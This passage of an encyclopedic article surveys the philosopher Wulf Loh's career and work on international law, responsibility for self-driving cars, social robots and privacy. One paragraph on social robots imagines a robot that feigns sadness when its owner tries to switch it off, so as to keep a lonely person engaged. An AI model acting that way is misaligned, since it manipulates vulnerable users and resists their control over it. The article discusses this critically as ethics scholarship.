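# Wulf Loh: career and work on the ethics of robots and AI

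## Education, doctorate and posts in Stuttgart and Tübingen

Wulf Loh is a German philosopher who works on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. He leads the Robotics and AI research group (R-Fair) at the University of Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW). He writes about responsibility for what people and machines do together, the limits on how a social robot may treat its user, and privacy. He has also written about how using AI can lead institutions to discount what people say about themselves, and has helped develop methods for turning ethical principles into requirements that engineers can check.

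Loh began working on machines fairly late, after studying philosophy, political science and international and European law in Heidelberg, in Bologna and at the Free University of Berlin. In 2009 he began a doctorate at Berlin's Humboldt University, in a graduate programme on constitutions beyond the state ("Verfassung jenseits des Staates"). From 2012 to 2018 he held a full-time research post at the University of Stuttgart's chair for philosophy of science and technology. In 2018 he received his doctorate and moved to the IZEW in Tübingen. Since 2021 he has been an *Akademischer Rat* there, a permanent post for research and teaching below the rank of professor. In the summer semester of 2023 he stood in for the professor of practical philosophy in Stuttgart. The dates come from the IZEW's profile, *Dr. Wulf Loh*.

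Judging by the seminars he taught, Loh's interests seem to have moved towards technology around 2017. Although his Stuttgart post was at a chair for the philosophy of technology, his seminars from 2012 to 2016 dealt with sovereignty, human rights, Rawls, Hegel, Habermas and global justice, and none had technology in its title. In 2017 he taught one on privacy and the public sphere and another on digitalisation and the future of work, followed in 2018 by "What is a social practice?" In Tübingen he has taught data literacy and the ethics of autonomous systems, but he has also continued to teach political philosophy, with seminars on Hannah Arendt, civil disobedience and, in 2026, Michel Foucault on power.

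As of November 2026, Loh still leads R-Fair. He also belongs to the coordination group of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, and takes part in several initiatives to put AI ethics into practice and certify it.

### The dissertation on international law

Loh's dissertation, published in 2019 as the 493-page book *Legitimität und Selbstbestimmung*, starts from the growing pressure on what he calls the principle of state consent, the idea that a treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. Consent is the main reason anyone can give for obeying international law, since no world parliament passed it. The pressure may come from cases where a government signs for a population that had no say in choosing it, or where a state withholds its consent and stays outside rules that protect everyone else. Such cases raise the question of what makes a norm legitimate if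 consent alone does not.

Loh sorts earlier answers into two camps. Theories of global justice bring a moral standard to international law from outside, while global constitutionalism looks for one inside the existing legal order. He wants to avoid the utopianism and conventionalism of rival strategies. Utopianism is presumably the fault of global justice theories, since a standard from outside may have no influence on the states it is meant for. Conventionalism would then be the fault of global constitutionalism, which risks approving whatever states happen to have agreed to if it takes its standard straight from existing law.

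Loh's own approach uses the idea of a social practice, a shared activity with rules, such as teaching or medical treatment, in which people hold roles that carry rights and duties. A teacher, for example, may set an exam and has to mark it fairly. A teacher who marks by the parents' income is failing by teaching's own standards. Loh treats international law as a practice in this sense, with participants that include states, courts, international organisations, liberation movements, legal scholars, companies and individuals.

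A "normative reconstruction" of such a practice identifies the values its participants already hold from how they behave and argue, then measures the practice against those values. Loh first sets out what belongs to international law as a practice and how its participants come to internalise its norms. He then divides the norms they appeal to into goals, values and what he calls structural norms. A long historical part follows, tracing sovereignty from the beginnings of classical international law to the United Nations, and the self-determination of peoples from the League of Nations through decolonisation to the present.

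Loh arrives at the value of collective self-determination, a people's power to govern itself. His main claim is that this value holds the practice of international law together and sustains it, and can therefore serve as a standard of legitimacy. The standard supplements state consent and gives it substance. Roughly, a state's signature should count because a people decides for itself through the state. Self-determination requires external non-domination, meaning that no foreign power can interfere with a people at will, and internal participation. Loh also discusses secession, forms of political autonomy and an assembly of peoples.

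Axel Honneth had already used the term "normative reconstruction" in *Das Recht der Freiheit* (2011). He belongs to critical theory, the tradition of social philosophy that Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno made famous in Frankfurt. Critical theorists in this line criticise a society by standards found in its own practices and institutions. This approach is attractive because people cannot dismiss a standard as foreign if they already live by it, but such standards may not be enough to justify the criticism. In *Gesellschaftskritik und die Krise der kritischen Theorie*, Greve asks what a scientific critique of society can rest on. He points out that critical theorists have faced this question many times, including from one another, and he sees the theory in a seemingly permanent crisis.

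Loh's argument depends on whether the historical part of his book is enough to single out one value that holds the practice together. States profess self-determination, but they also profess territorial integrity and often act from self-interest. Another reader of the same history might conclude that the central value is stability or peace. And when a region wants to secede, both the region and the state it would leave can claim to speak for a people. Loh was clearly aware of the difficulty, since he gives self-interest and secession their own sections.

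Loh reused much of his dissertation's conceptual framework in work on other subjects. His account of privacy, which he published as an article in 2018, the year of his doctorate, also draws on roles, norms and practices.

### Anonymous protest online

Loh, who has also examined why legal norms deserve obedience, asks in "Anonymity, Fidelity to Law, and Digital Civil Disobedience" (2023) when hacktivism, meaning illegal digital protest, is justifiable. He assumes that people have a pro tanto obligation to obey the law, which stronger reasons can outweigh, and takes three criteria from the liberal theory of civil disobedience: publicity, non-violence and fidelity to law. The third is difficult for hacktivists to meet. Protesters who block a road and wait for the police show respect for the legal order by accepting punishment, but hacktivists tend to stay anonymous, which casts doubt on that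 respect. Loh replies that accepting the legal consequences is not a necessary condition, because there are other ways to show fidelity to law. This removes one objection to hacktivism, but it does not justify any particular hack, which still has to meet the other criteria. The argument also depends heavily on how convincing the alternatives are, because fraudsters can hide behind anonymity too.

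Loh has continued to work on the subject, publishing an article on the criterion of non-violence in digital space in 2024 and speaking on anonymity again in 2025, in Rome. His wider concern is how digital technology affects democracy. In *Civil Disobedience and the Digital Public Sphere*, he writes that the public sphere of a modern democracy serves participation, control and social integration. An earlier article, "The Gamification of Political Participation" (2019), relates to the participatory function. Gamification applies motivational techniques from games to other settings, and its advocates hope it will draw citizens to participation platforms and keep them there longer.

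### The IZEW and R-Fair

Loh does this work at the IZEW, which practises what it calls "ethics in the sciences", where ethicists engage critically with development processes and design decisions from the very beginning instead of judging a finished product. Ammicht Quinn and Potthast (2015) marked 25 years of this approach with *Ethik in den Wissenschaften*, a volume of fifty perspectives. In its annual review for 2023, the IZEW reported that it had replaced its departments with six research groups, each under one head, and that Loh headed the group for AI and robotics. The other five cover education, integrative research, media ethics and the philosophy of technology, sustainable development, and security.

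On IZEW's *Research group* page, R-Fair describes its subject as the ethics of human-machine interaction, especially in hybrid systems, where a human acts together with a physical robot or just an algorithm. The group's topics include fairness, autonomy, manipulation, privacy, automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and the effects of such systems on democratic processes.

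R-Fair pursues these topics in two ways. Its members join technology projects and work on the ethical side of the design while they can still change it. IZEW's *Ethical and societal aspects of autonomous robotics (EGAR)* calls people in this position "embedded ethicists". The group also practises social criticism, drawing on philosophy, social science and media studies. It asks whether a technology is acceptable at all, how it affects social justice and cohesion, and whether it delivers the promised objectivity or quick "techno-fix". The two approaches can conflict, since an embedded ethicist helps to improve a product that a social critic may decide nobody should build.

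Loh combined the two in the title of his essay "Kritische Theorie als Ethik in den Wissenschaften" (critical theory as ethics in the sciences). It appeared in *Ich lehne mich jetzt mal ganz konkret aus dem Fenster* (2023), a volume in honour of Thomas Potthast, who had been joint spokesperson of the IZEW with Regina Ammicht Quinn since 2014. Critical theory suits this work better than one might expect, because a critic who uses standards from inside a practice can start from what engineers already say they want. If they want a care robot to help old people live independently, the critic can ask whether the design achieves this. A critic from outside would first have to persuade the team to adopt a new goal. The approach has the general weakness that Greve's question exposes. If a team's own aims are limited, or its funding depends on not looking too closely, criticism from within will be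 limited too. R-Fair therefore has good reason to continue the broader social criticism alongside the project work.

The table lists the group's projects as they appeared on IZEW's list in February 2026. IZEW names Loh as head of the group but doesn't name a leader for any project, so the table marks none as his. The oldest projects began before the institute formed its current research groups.

| Project | Subject | Dates |
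|---|---|---|
| NIKA | User-centred interaction design for robots | 2018–2021 |
| AITE | AI, trustworthiness and explainability | 2020–2023 |
| DAMA | An assistant for control over one's own data | 2020–2023 |
| LOUISA | A learning model for the analysis of movement | 2020–2023 |
| PEGASUS | Police collection and analysis of mass data on organised crime | 2020–2023 |
| PREVENT | Training in measures against digital disinformation campaigns | 2022–2025 |
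| EGAR | Ethical and social aspects of autonomous robotics | 2023–2026 |
| Interaktiver Blick | Surveillance images in digital games | 2023–2026 |
| KI-T-Ü | Exercises in the responsible use of AI tools at university | 2023–2026 |
| VIKING | Trustworthy AI for police applications | no dates listed |

Two of the ten projects are about policing. AITE, the most theoretical, was a joint project of the IZEW and the ethics and philosophy lab of Tübingen's research cluster on machine learning. The University of Tübingen explains its starting point with the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "train". The classifier may have picked up on the train, the rails or something else, and nobody can tell which from the label alone. One subproject examined what counts as an explanation by scientific standards. Another examined the moral norms for explanations, starting from a classification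 of morally loaded cases of automated decision-making. The third examined what "trust" in an AI system means and how it relates to explainability. Loh spoke on automated pain detection at a Tübingen conference of the same name in 2023.

### Colleagues and co-authors

Loh's best-known co-author in robot ethics is fellow philosopher Janina Loh. They wrote a chapter on autonomy and responsibility in hybrid systems (2017) and edited the volume *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2022).

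Loh published two articles with the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn in 2019, one on self-driving cars and one on smart glasses in education. Studies had suggested that students who learn with smart glasses perform better, but Misselhorn and Loh were more interested in what kind of knowledge the students acquire. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. According to PhilPeople's summary, Misselhorn and Loh argue that smart glasses promote understanding, which they treat as a series of cases of knowing how.

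Hauke Behrendt's connection with Loh goes back at least to the dissertation years. Loh's bibliography includes an unpublished handout by Behrendt, "Kritik immanenter Kritik" ("Critique of Immanent Critique"), from a Berlin workshop on Honneth's book in February 2012. The two later edited *Privatsphäre 4.0* (2019), a volume on privacy, with Misselhorn and Tobias Matzner, and wrote an article on consent and algorithmic discrimination (2022).

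Nora Fronemann and Kathrin Pollmann brought in research on user experience, the study of how people experience using a product. In 2022 they and Loh wrote about robots that influence their users, and in 2023 they wrote on the subject again with Daniel Ziegler. Lou Brandner, a member of R-Fair, works on AI and data ethics using qualitative social research methods. The selected publications on Loh's profile include none he wrote with Brandner, so their connection is through the group. Loh has also written with researchers outside these circles. He wrote with the computer security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Yasemin Acar on moral dilemmas in their field (2023), and with Leonie Bossert on why a large language model's carbon footprint is not enough to judge its sustainability (2025).

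## Responsibility for self-driving cars and the limits of social robots

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this may happen when an autonomous weapon kills someone. Blaming the programmers would be unfair because they could not fully predict or control what the weapon would do. The commanding officer's orders did not fully determine its actions either. The weapon acted for itself, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

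In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) doubts that unpredictability alone creates such a gap. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, precisely because they knew they couldn't predict what it would do. Sparrow's argument therefore works only if the machine is an agent in some stronger sense.

Self-driving cars made the question of responsibility a practical one. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted "some responsibility". Three months later a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck, killing the man in the Tesla. The company said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

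### The car and its driver as one unit

In *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, Wulf Loh and Janina Loh (2017) try to avoid the gap by distributing responsibility among engineers, driver and driving system. They start from the traditional notion of responsibility, which requires a person to be able to communicate, act autonomously and judge. Acting autonomously includes knowing the likely consequences and having some influence over events. People have these abilities to different degrees, so responsibility comes in degrees too. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh 2020) later set out the traditional notion in much the same way.

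Responsibility is a relation with five elements: someone is responsible for something, to an authority, towards a person affected, and under certain norms. For example, a thief is responsible for stealing a book, to a judge, towards the book's owner, and under the criminal code.

In *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2018), Janina Loh takes up Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's approach of asking whether a machine performs the function of a human ability, leaving aside whether it has an inner life. Wulf Loh suggested adding the philosopher Stephen Darwall's four kinds of autonomy. Of these, a machine can imitate acting on the strongest reasons, and it can change its internal states without external stimulus. Choosing one's own ends and reflecting on one's own moral principles will probably remain human abilities for a long time.

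Janina Loh concludes that a driving system has about as much capacity for responsibility as an infant or an animal. One reason given, that such systems cannot learn, is now outdated because developers train driving software on large amounts of data. But this training doesn't enable a car to reflect on its principles, so the low ranking still seems right.

The chapter then uses the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's concept of a responsibility network, which Loh suggested adopting. In such a network, everyone involved in an event bears responsibility to the degree that they have the necessary abilities. In road traffic, the network can include the driver, the owner, the seller, the programmers, driving instructors and other road users. People can answer for parts of road traffic, such as the safety of a junction or the quality of a driver's training, though no single person could answer for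 all of it.

Within the network, the car and its driver form a hybrid system. As Schwendinger (2024) summarises the idea in *It wasn't me*, the members of a hybrid system remain distinguishable and at least partly autonomous, but a shared goal, such as getting from A to B, makes them a "plural subject". This unit can take on a shared responsibility that differs from that of the engineers or anyone else in the network.

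The Lohs then discuss dilemmas modelled on trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone must choose who will be harmed. They conclude that as long as the car has something like a driver, the driver must be responsible for moral decisions that traffic rules leave open. By Schwendinger's account, the driving system, together with its developers and manufacturer, is responsible for normal driving. Moral decisions should stay with the driver because it would be paternalistic for a manufacturer or another outside authority to dictate them all.

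An example from Janina Loh's article shows how this might work. A self-driving ambulance is taking a badly injured teenager to hospital when another teenager steps into the road. Braking hard would kill the patient, and driving on would kill the pedestrian. Suppose that the ambulance has a driver and that traffic rules don't settle the matter. Steering and detecting the pedestrian are part of normal driving, so the developers and manufacturer are responsible for any fault in either. If a sensor failed because the owner had skipped a service, the owner shares that responsibility. The driver must choose between the two teenagers and is responsible for that choice to the one who was harmed.

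However, no driver can weigh two lives in half a second, so the decision would have to come earlier. Schwendinger reads the chapter as supporting individual "ethics settings", with which drivers tell the car in advance how to behave in such cases. This makes the charge of paternalism harder to sustain. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, but a manufacturer that programs every car to protect pedestrians restricts drivers for the good of others, much as a speed limit does. Pedestrians have as much at stake as drivers but cannot change the settings. The charge is more convincing where only the driver is at risk, such as when the car must either hit a wall or drive into a ditch.

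The network also needs a way to divide responsibility into shares. Schwendinger proposes using speed as a measure, so that the faster someone allows the car to go, the more responsibility they bear for a crash. One advantage is that investigators can find out who set the speed. In the fatal Tesla crash, the driver had set the cruise control to 74 miles per hour, 9 above the limit, less than two minutes before the collision. Speed is little help in assigning responsibility for a faulty sensor, though, so it could be only one measure among several.

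### Drivers who look away, and cars without drivers

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) think it unfair to expect drivers of automated cars to prevent accidents. According to Nyholm, they argue that accidents will be so rare that people cannot reasonably be expected to pay enough attention to step in. They also think the law should not single out drivers whose cars hit someone, because everyone who uses such a car creates the same risk and only bad luck determines who causes harm. They would therefore hold all users collectively responsible, through compulsory insurance or a tax.

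The point about attention is hard to answer if the Lohs expect the driver to intervene at the last moment. In 2022 Mercedes received a German permit for a system that let drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, as long as they could take over within eight seconds. At 60 kilometres per hour a car covers more than 130 metres in that time, so a handover could come too late if someone stepped out 20 metres ahead.

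Ethics settings avoid this problem because drivers choose them while the car is parked, but they don't avoid the problem of luck. If a thousand drivers choose the same setting and one of them meets a pedestrian, all thousand made the same moral decision. The Lohs could say that each driver is responsible for choosing the setting and that insurance should pay for the harm. That would combine the two proposals fairly well, but drivers would then be responsible only for accepting a risk, which is less than being responsible for a death.

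Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to do other things while an automated system drives, but they must remain aware. According to the Goethe-Institut's interview *Self-driving Cars: A Question of Individual Cases?*, the law doesn't clearly define what this means, so the courts have to decide. Drivers can also be criminally liable when using an automated system. The interview gives the example of a parking assistant that injures a child because its sensors are dirty. The driver could be liable because a driver who thinks ahead would have anticipated both the dirty sensors and the child.

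The chapter's conclusion applies only to cars with something like a driver, and some cars now have none. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and Germany has permitted autonomous vehicles in specified areas since 2021. German law assigns their oversight to a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from outside. The supervisor can deal with a car that has stopped at a blocked road, but is hardly in a position to choose between two teenagers.

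In these cars, the moral decisions fall to the people who write the software and the legislators who set limits on it. The Goethe-Institut interview mentions one limit, that the system may not prioritise people by individual attributes, so it couldn't spare the younger of two pedestrians because of their age. If the same rule applied to ethics settings in cars with drivers, it would remove some of the choices that the Lohs want to leave to the individual.

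There is also a danger that responsibility in a network will shift to the nearest human. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Schwendinger recounts that the system reportedly had significant safety flaws, but Uber faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a television show, with negligent homicide. Her inattention was a serious failing, but it was also the kind to expect if Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are right.

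### Nyholm's rival account

Nyholm also treats the human and the machine as acting together, but he puts all the responsibility on the humans. An automated car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to someone who can stop or update it. But it cannot defend its actions or change them in response to criticism, which a responsible agent must be able to do. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves on a parent's instructions. The child does most of the work, but the parent set the goal and supervises.

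Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun, but the adult planned the robbery and is responsible for it. A person who supervises a car on autopilot is in the adult's position. If the manufacturer monitors the cars and keeps updating them, responsibility shifts towards the engineers. To decide who is responsible, Nyholm asks who can start or stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works. He leaves the hardest cases open, such as a car that takes its destination from the owner and its driving style from the company. He also accepts that a machine beyond human control could create a real gap in responsibility.

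The two accounts often hold the same people responsible but differ over what the car adds. For the Lohs, the car and driver can share responsibility as a unit, but if the car is morally comparable to an infant, it is unclear what its share amounts to. Passing that share to the engineers gives a result close to Nyholm's view, while leaving it with the car means that nobody can answer for it and part of the responsibility gap returns. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) adds to the difficulty by arguing that robots could never be morally responsible because, as products of engineering, they cannot have the necessary autonomy. The concept of a hybrid system still helps to describe how car and driver act together, but Nyholm's account seems clearer about who should answer for what they do.

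Nyholm's account may not satisfy victims, though. John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished for a harm but no one is a fitting target. In a 2020 reply to Nyholm, Roos de Jong questions whether his account also closes this gap. An engineer may be the right person to explain a crash and prevent the next one, yet have done nothing that deserves punishment. The Lohs' network has the same difficulty, perhaps to a greater degree, because it divides responsibility among many people who may each have done only a little wrong, and blame is harder to divide than compensation.

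Janina Loh later became more sceptical of such attempts to repair the traditional concept of responsibility. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh argue that replacing the individual subject with a network or a hybrid system doesn't save the concept, which requires a subject who can communicate, act and judge. They explore an alternative based on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins with another person's demand for a response. On this view, the immediate answer to "who is responsible?" is "I am". That is an attractive attitude for an engineer after a crash, but it gives a court little help in dividing the costs among five companies. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh admit that the approach is not easy to extend beyond encounters between individuals.

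### How a safety technology can defeat its own aim

In 2019 Wulf Loh used the network again, with Catrin Misselhorn, to address a problem that may arise before any crash, when a car's safety features change how people behave. They call this a perverse incentive. The definition reproduced on PhilPeople describes it as a feature of an action, technology or policy that invites behaviour that negates the main goal of the people who introduced it.

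A perverse incentive destroys the benefit a technology was meant to bring, whereas an ordinary side effect is a drawback to weigh against that benefit. Suppose driver assistance would prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone kept watching the road. If some drivers trust it too much and look at their phones, causing 20 deaths, the technology still saves 80 lives. If the inattention spreads until it causes 120 deaths, the roads are more dangerous than before, and introducing the technology for the sake of safety was irrational, judged by that aim. Loh and Misselhorn distinguish three phases in this process, and the incentive becomes perverse only in the last. The process can stop earlier, so regulators who monitor it closely have a chance to intervene.

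The drivers in this example need not be irrational. Someone who wants to answer messages on the way to work gets what they want from the car, at a small extra risk. Whoever introduced the system did so for safety, but the driver may not share that goal, so the problem is hard to solve with warnings alone. In the 2016 Tesla crash, the driver ignored several warnings to put his hands back on the wheel.

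Loh and Misselhorn are concerned with partially automated cars, which still need a human for some of the driving. Their evidence that drivers already behave in harmful ways is thin, since it comes from confidential interviews and they knew of no systematic study. They were mainly interested in whether incentives for such behavior are possible and what would follow ethically. A plausible mechanism is enough for that purpose, but it does not show that automated cars have made any road more dangerous.

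Loh and Misselhorn conclude that manufacturers and buyers share responsibility for preventing the problem, even if a manufacturer cares most about sales and a buyer about comfort. They argue that both belong to a network and must act on its common goal, which Loh and Misselhorn take to be traffic safety. A company couldn't excuse a distracting display by saying that safety was never its main aim.

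Safety may not be the network's common goal. People build roads to get somewhere, and Germany allows long stretches of motorway without a speed limit although slower traffic would be safer. Loh's dissertation has a similar difficulty, since it singles out self-determination as the value that holds international law together. The argument about traffic needs only the weaker claim that everyone on the road has good reason to reject a safety feature that makes crashes more likely, even if mobility is the main purpose of traffic.

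### Robots that know what their users want

Social robots, which are designed to interact with people as companions or helpers, also depend on their users' trust. R-Fair's NIKA project dealt with the design of interaction between robots and their users, and Loh's two articles with Fronemann and Pollmann concern the ethics of such design.

"Should my robot know what's best for me?" (2022) starts from the problem of acceptance. People will keep using a robot only if it works and they enjoy interacting with it. Designers can apply established principles from user experience research to make a robot's behaviour comfortable and good for the user's well-being. But if they consider only these principles, a pleasant interaction can conflict with respect for the user's autonomy.

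A robot in the home of an older man who sleeps badly might learn that coffee in the evening keeps him awake, and stop offering him any after six. He would sleep better and like the robot more, but he would have lost a decision without noticing. The robot could ask him each time, but that would soon become a nuisance. It could instead explain the pattern once, let him decide on a rule and make the rule easy to change. This would be slightly less convenient but would leave the decision with him. The charge of paternalism fits this case better than it fits a car that protects pedestrians, because the robot is overriding the man's wishes for his own good.

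The 2023 article is about the line between entertainment and manipulation. A robot that tells jokes or remembers a favourite song influences its user, usually in an acceptable way. Philosophers often call influence manipulative when it bypasses people's judgement or exploits their weaknesses. By this standard, the same behaviour can be acceptable in one situation and manipulative in another. A robot that acts sad when its owner wants to switch it off may be charming in a game, but if it does so to keep a lonely person talking for another hour, it is exploiting their loneliness. Asking users whether they enjoyed themselves won't reveal the difference, because people can enjoy being manipulated.

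Loh's work on perverse incentives suggests a further test. If a care home buys a robot to reduce loneliness and residents then stop visiting one another, the robot may be defeating its purpose. Satisfaction scores could still rise, so the home would have to compare how much contact residents had with other people before and after the robot arrived.

The two Lohs' volume *Social Robotics and the Good Life* examines which ethical norms should apply to emotional bonds between people and robots. In their introduction, they expect robot companions to become more common in elder care, child rearing and education. People can bond with animals, plants and sometimes even objects, so a robot doesn't need feelings of its own for someone to become attached to it. The question of norms remains even if robots are not responsible agents, because a child can love a robot that understands nothing, and its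 designers still have to decide how far to encourage that love.

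## Privacy, discrimination and whose knowledge counts

Before he wrote about social robots, Loh had an account of what makes it acceptable to collect personal data, such as a robot's record of how its owner sleeps. *A practice–theoretical account of privacy* (Loh 2018) separates what privacy is from why anyone should value it, two questions that most authors answer together. Someone who defines privacy by its contribution to personal autonomy, for instance, has already decided why it matters. Loh wants a definition that people can share even if they care about different things, such as autonomy, intimacy or democracy, or come from cultures that value privacy differently.

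The definition also has to cover everything people ordinarily call private. Loh reduces this to two kinds. Decisional privacy concerns the freedom to live in one's own way, for example in choosing clothes or a partner. Informational privacy concerns what others can find out about a person. Loh argues that cases involving the home or the body, which some philosophers treat as a further domain, always belong to one of these two kinds. A hidden camera in a bedroom violates informational privacy, while a neighbour who walks in and gives orders violates decisional privacy.

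### Standard authority

Loh's central concept is standard authority, which he takes from the philosopher Titus Stahl. Anyone with a role essential to a social practice has the standing to criticise how the other participants perform their roles, and the others owe them an answer. A judge has far more power than a defendant, but each has the same standing to criticise the other's conduct. This standing extends to the rules themselves, so a defendant can object both that the judge broke a rule and that the rule is bad.

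Loh calls a role constitutive if the practice could not exist without it, and accidental otherwise. If a visitor enters a church in unsuitable clothes and the congregation objects, the visitor owes them an explanation. Passers-by outside may also object, but their role is accidental, so the visitor can ignore them. Decisional privacy is the freedom not to answer such objections. People have informational privacy when the others in a practice, especially those who collect data about them, recognise them as having an equal say in the rules for that data.

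In *Social pathologies of informational privacy* (2022), Loh gives the example of a doctor who asks a patient about his medical history. When he objects that she can't tell him what to do, she explains that she needs the history to diagnose him. He may not be persuaded, but by giving a reason she has treated him as someone she must answer to. If he adds that doctors shouldn't know about patients' records at all, he is challenging the rule itself. She owes him an answer to that too, though she doesn't have to agree.

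Suppose that the clinic now sends patients' scans to a software company to train a diagnostic program. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate to its context. For example, it may be appropriate to share a fact with a patient's doctor but not with their employer. If patients expect their scans to stay with the people treating them, sending the scans to a company violates the norms of the clinic.

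Loh agrees that these norms vary with context, but asks what gives them their authority. If clinics have shared scans for ten years, sharing may have become the norm, and Nissenbaum at first argued for a presumption in favour of the status quo. On Loh's account, the arrangement is deficient, however old it is, if patients never had a real opportunity to contest it. Nissenbaum could reach the same conclusion, because she also judges norms by wider moral and political values. Loh objects that those values come from outside the practice. He looks for a standard within it, as he did in his dissertation on international law.

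He bases this standard on what keeps a practice going. Loh argues that people uphold a practice only if they can see themselves as having a say in it, and that coercion alone cannot replace that motive. A practice that systematically ignores some of its participants therefore undermines itself. This is probably the weakest step in the theory. Loh concedes that such practices can survive for a long time and may even look more stable at first, because they become rigid. People still use social networks that have collected data for many years under terms few users read. If the decline can take any length of time, it is hard to say what would count against the prediction. Patients' claim to a say seems easier to defend on the ordinary moral ground that the scans are of their bodies, but Loh leaves such arguments to other theories.

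Loh also accepts that people can have informational privacy while controlling almost none of their information, as long as they had an equal say in the norms. On this view, villagers who freely agreed to read one another's letters would still have privacy. Most people would say the villagers had given up their privacy by a fair procedure. The theory may be better at explaining when a privacy arrangement is legitimate than at defining privacy.

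### When consent is only a form

A company cannot collect personal data without people to collect it from, so on Loh's theory those people have a constitutive role and deserve an equal say. Loh concludes that formal consent to the terms of service is not enough. Users also need to understand the company's practices well enough to criticise them, and they cannot do this if the small print is incomprehensible.

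In his 2019 chapter "Sozialontologische Bedingungen von Privatheit" (social-ontological conditions of privacy), Loh answers an objection he calls the "super-skilled performer" argument. According to PhilPeople's summary, the argument starts from the high level of knowledge, including economic knowledge, that is necessary. The idea seems to be that a company that gives its users forty pages of terms treats them as exceptionally competent, so they can hardly complain that it fails to recognise them. Loh returns to the argument in 2022 and replies that this recognition is a pretence, since few users have the legal and technical knowledge to follow what the company does, and the company keeps important parts of it secret. The reply is convincing, because a company that really took its users for experts would expect detailed objections and employ people to answer them.

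The 2022 article also explains how such failures can become permanent. Loh calls them social pathologies, a term he takes over from Axel Honneth. A single doctor who gossips about a patient is not a pathology. A pathology exists when the structure of a practice keeps a whole group from having a say. Loh distinguishes four types of distortion that can do this:

- **Epistemic:** people cannot find out or understand what happens to their data, for example because companies keep their methods secret.
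- **Cognitive:** the collection hides behind another activity, so that someone who clicks a "like" button thinks only of their friends.
- **Psychomotivational:** designers exploit known psychological effects, with endless news feeds or videos that start by themselves.
- **Power-relational:** a platform becomes so hard to avoid that its users take its rules for something natural and beyond their control.

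The distinctions are useful because each problem needs a different remedy. Plainer terms would help against secrecy, but they wouldn't help a parent who already understands the terms and has no other way to follow the school's parents' group. Loh limits himself to diagnosis, leaving the economic causes to theories such as Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism". He doesn't say whether people should repair or abandon a pathological practice.

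Consent can also harm the people who give it. In *Informed consent and algorithmic discrimination*, Behrendt and Loh (2022) doubt that sharing or selling data is as voluntary as it looks, and argue that members of vulnerable groups are often more likely to do it. Suppose a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it record their trips. A cleaner who is short of money has more reason to accept than a wealthy lawyer. If she drives to work at night, the insurer's program may rate her as high risk and raise her premium the following year. She would then be worse off because of a disadvantage she already had, even though she consented.

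Behrendt and Loh say that such practices are a morally wrong form of discrimination because they "compound historical injustices", a phrase from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. The harm can also recur, because the extra data exposes the same people to further automated decisions.

How often this happens depends partly on who accepts the discounts. Withholding data also carries risks. The insurer can apply what it learned from the cleaner to other night workers who shared nothing, and a program trained without data on a group may work badly for that group. Because an individual's decision to share or refuse gives little protection, there is reason to regulate what insurers may infer and to rely less on consent.

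### An assistant that controls the other assistants

In their 2025 article "Data autonomy and privacy in the smart home", Loh and Alexander Orlowski argue for a "meta-assistant", a program that controls the voice assistants and other networked devices in a home. The proposal came out of the DAMA project. *DAMA* (Ruff, Horch and colleagues, 2021), which Loh and Orlowski co-wrote, had described the project's plans. Loh and Orlowski cite a survey of 1,000 Germans in which 43 per cent had a smart speaker in the bedroom. Such speakers sometimes switch on when nobody has said the wake word.

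The meta-assistant keeps every device active at level 1 and only certain devices and sensors active at levels 2 to 9, and a final mode gives maximum privacy. A resident who has friends over can change the level once instead of adjusting every device. The assistant can also use machine learning to recognise the situation and choose a level itself. It tells residents which sensors are active, and it can turn off its own speech recognition or shut down completely.

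This answers part of the worry about consent, because residents can see data collection that would otherwise stay hidden, and deciding about one evening is easier than deciding about nine devices. It helps their guests less. A resident can choose a stricter level when friends visit, but the friends have no control over it, even though the microphones pick up their voices too. On Loh's theory, the friends have a constitutive role and should have a say. Ruff and colleagues also want the assistant to learn users' privacy habits from their behaviour, but it would then learn a low standard from a resident who has grown used to constant recording.

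The assistant also cannot influence what a manufacturer does with the data once a device is on. It gives residents a better way to switch devices off, but not an equal say in the rules. It also wouldn't help the cleaner, who loses her discount if she turns the recording off. The DAMA grant also funded Loh's 2022 article on social pathologies, which fits awkwardly with the assistant. Loh argues there that the fault lies in the structure of data collection, while the assistant leaves that structure in place and gives each household a tool for coping with it.

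### Epistemic injustice

People can make little use of a right to object if nobody believes them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their group had little part in shaping the concepts that everyone uses. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" became common, many women had no accepted way to describe what their employers were doing to them.

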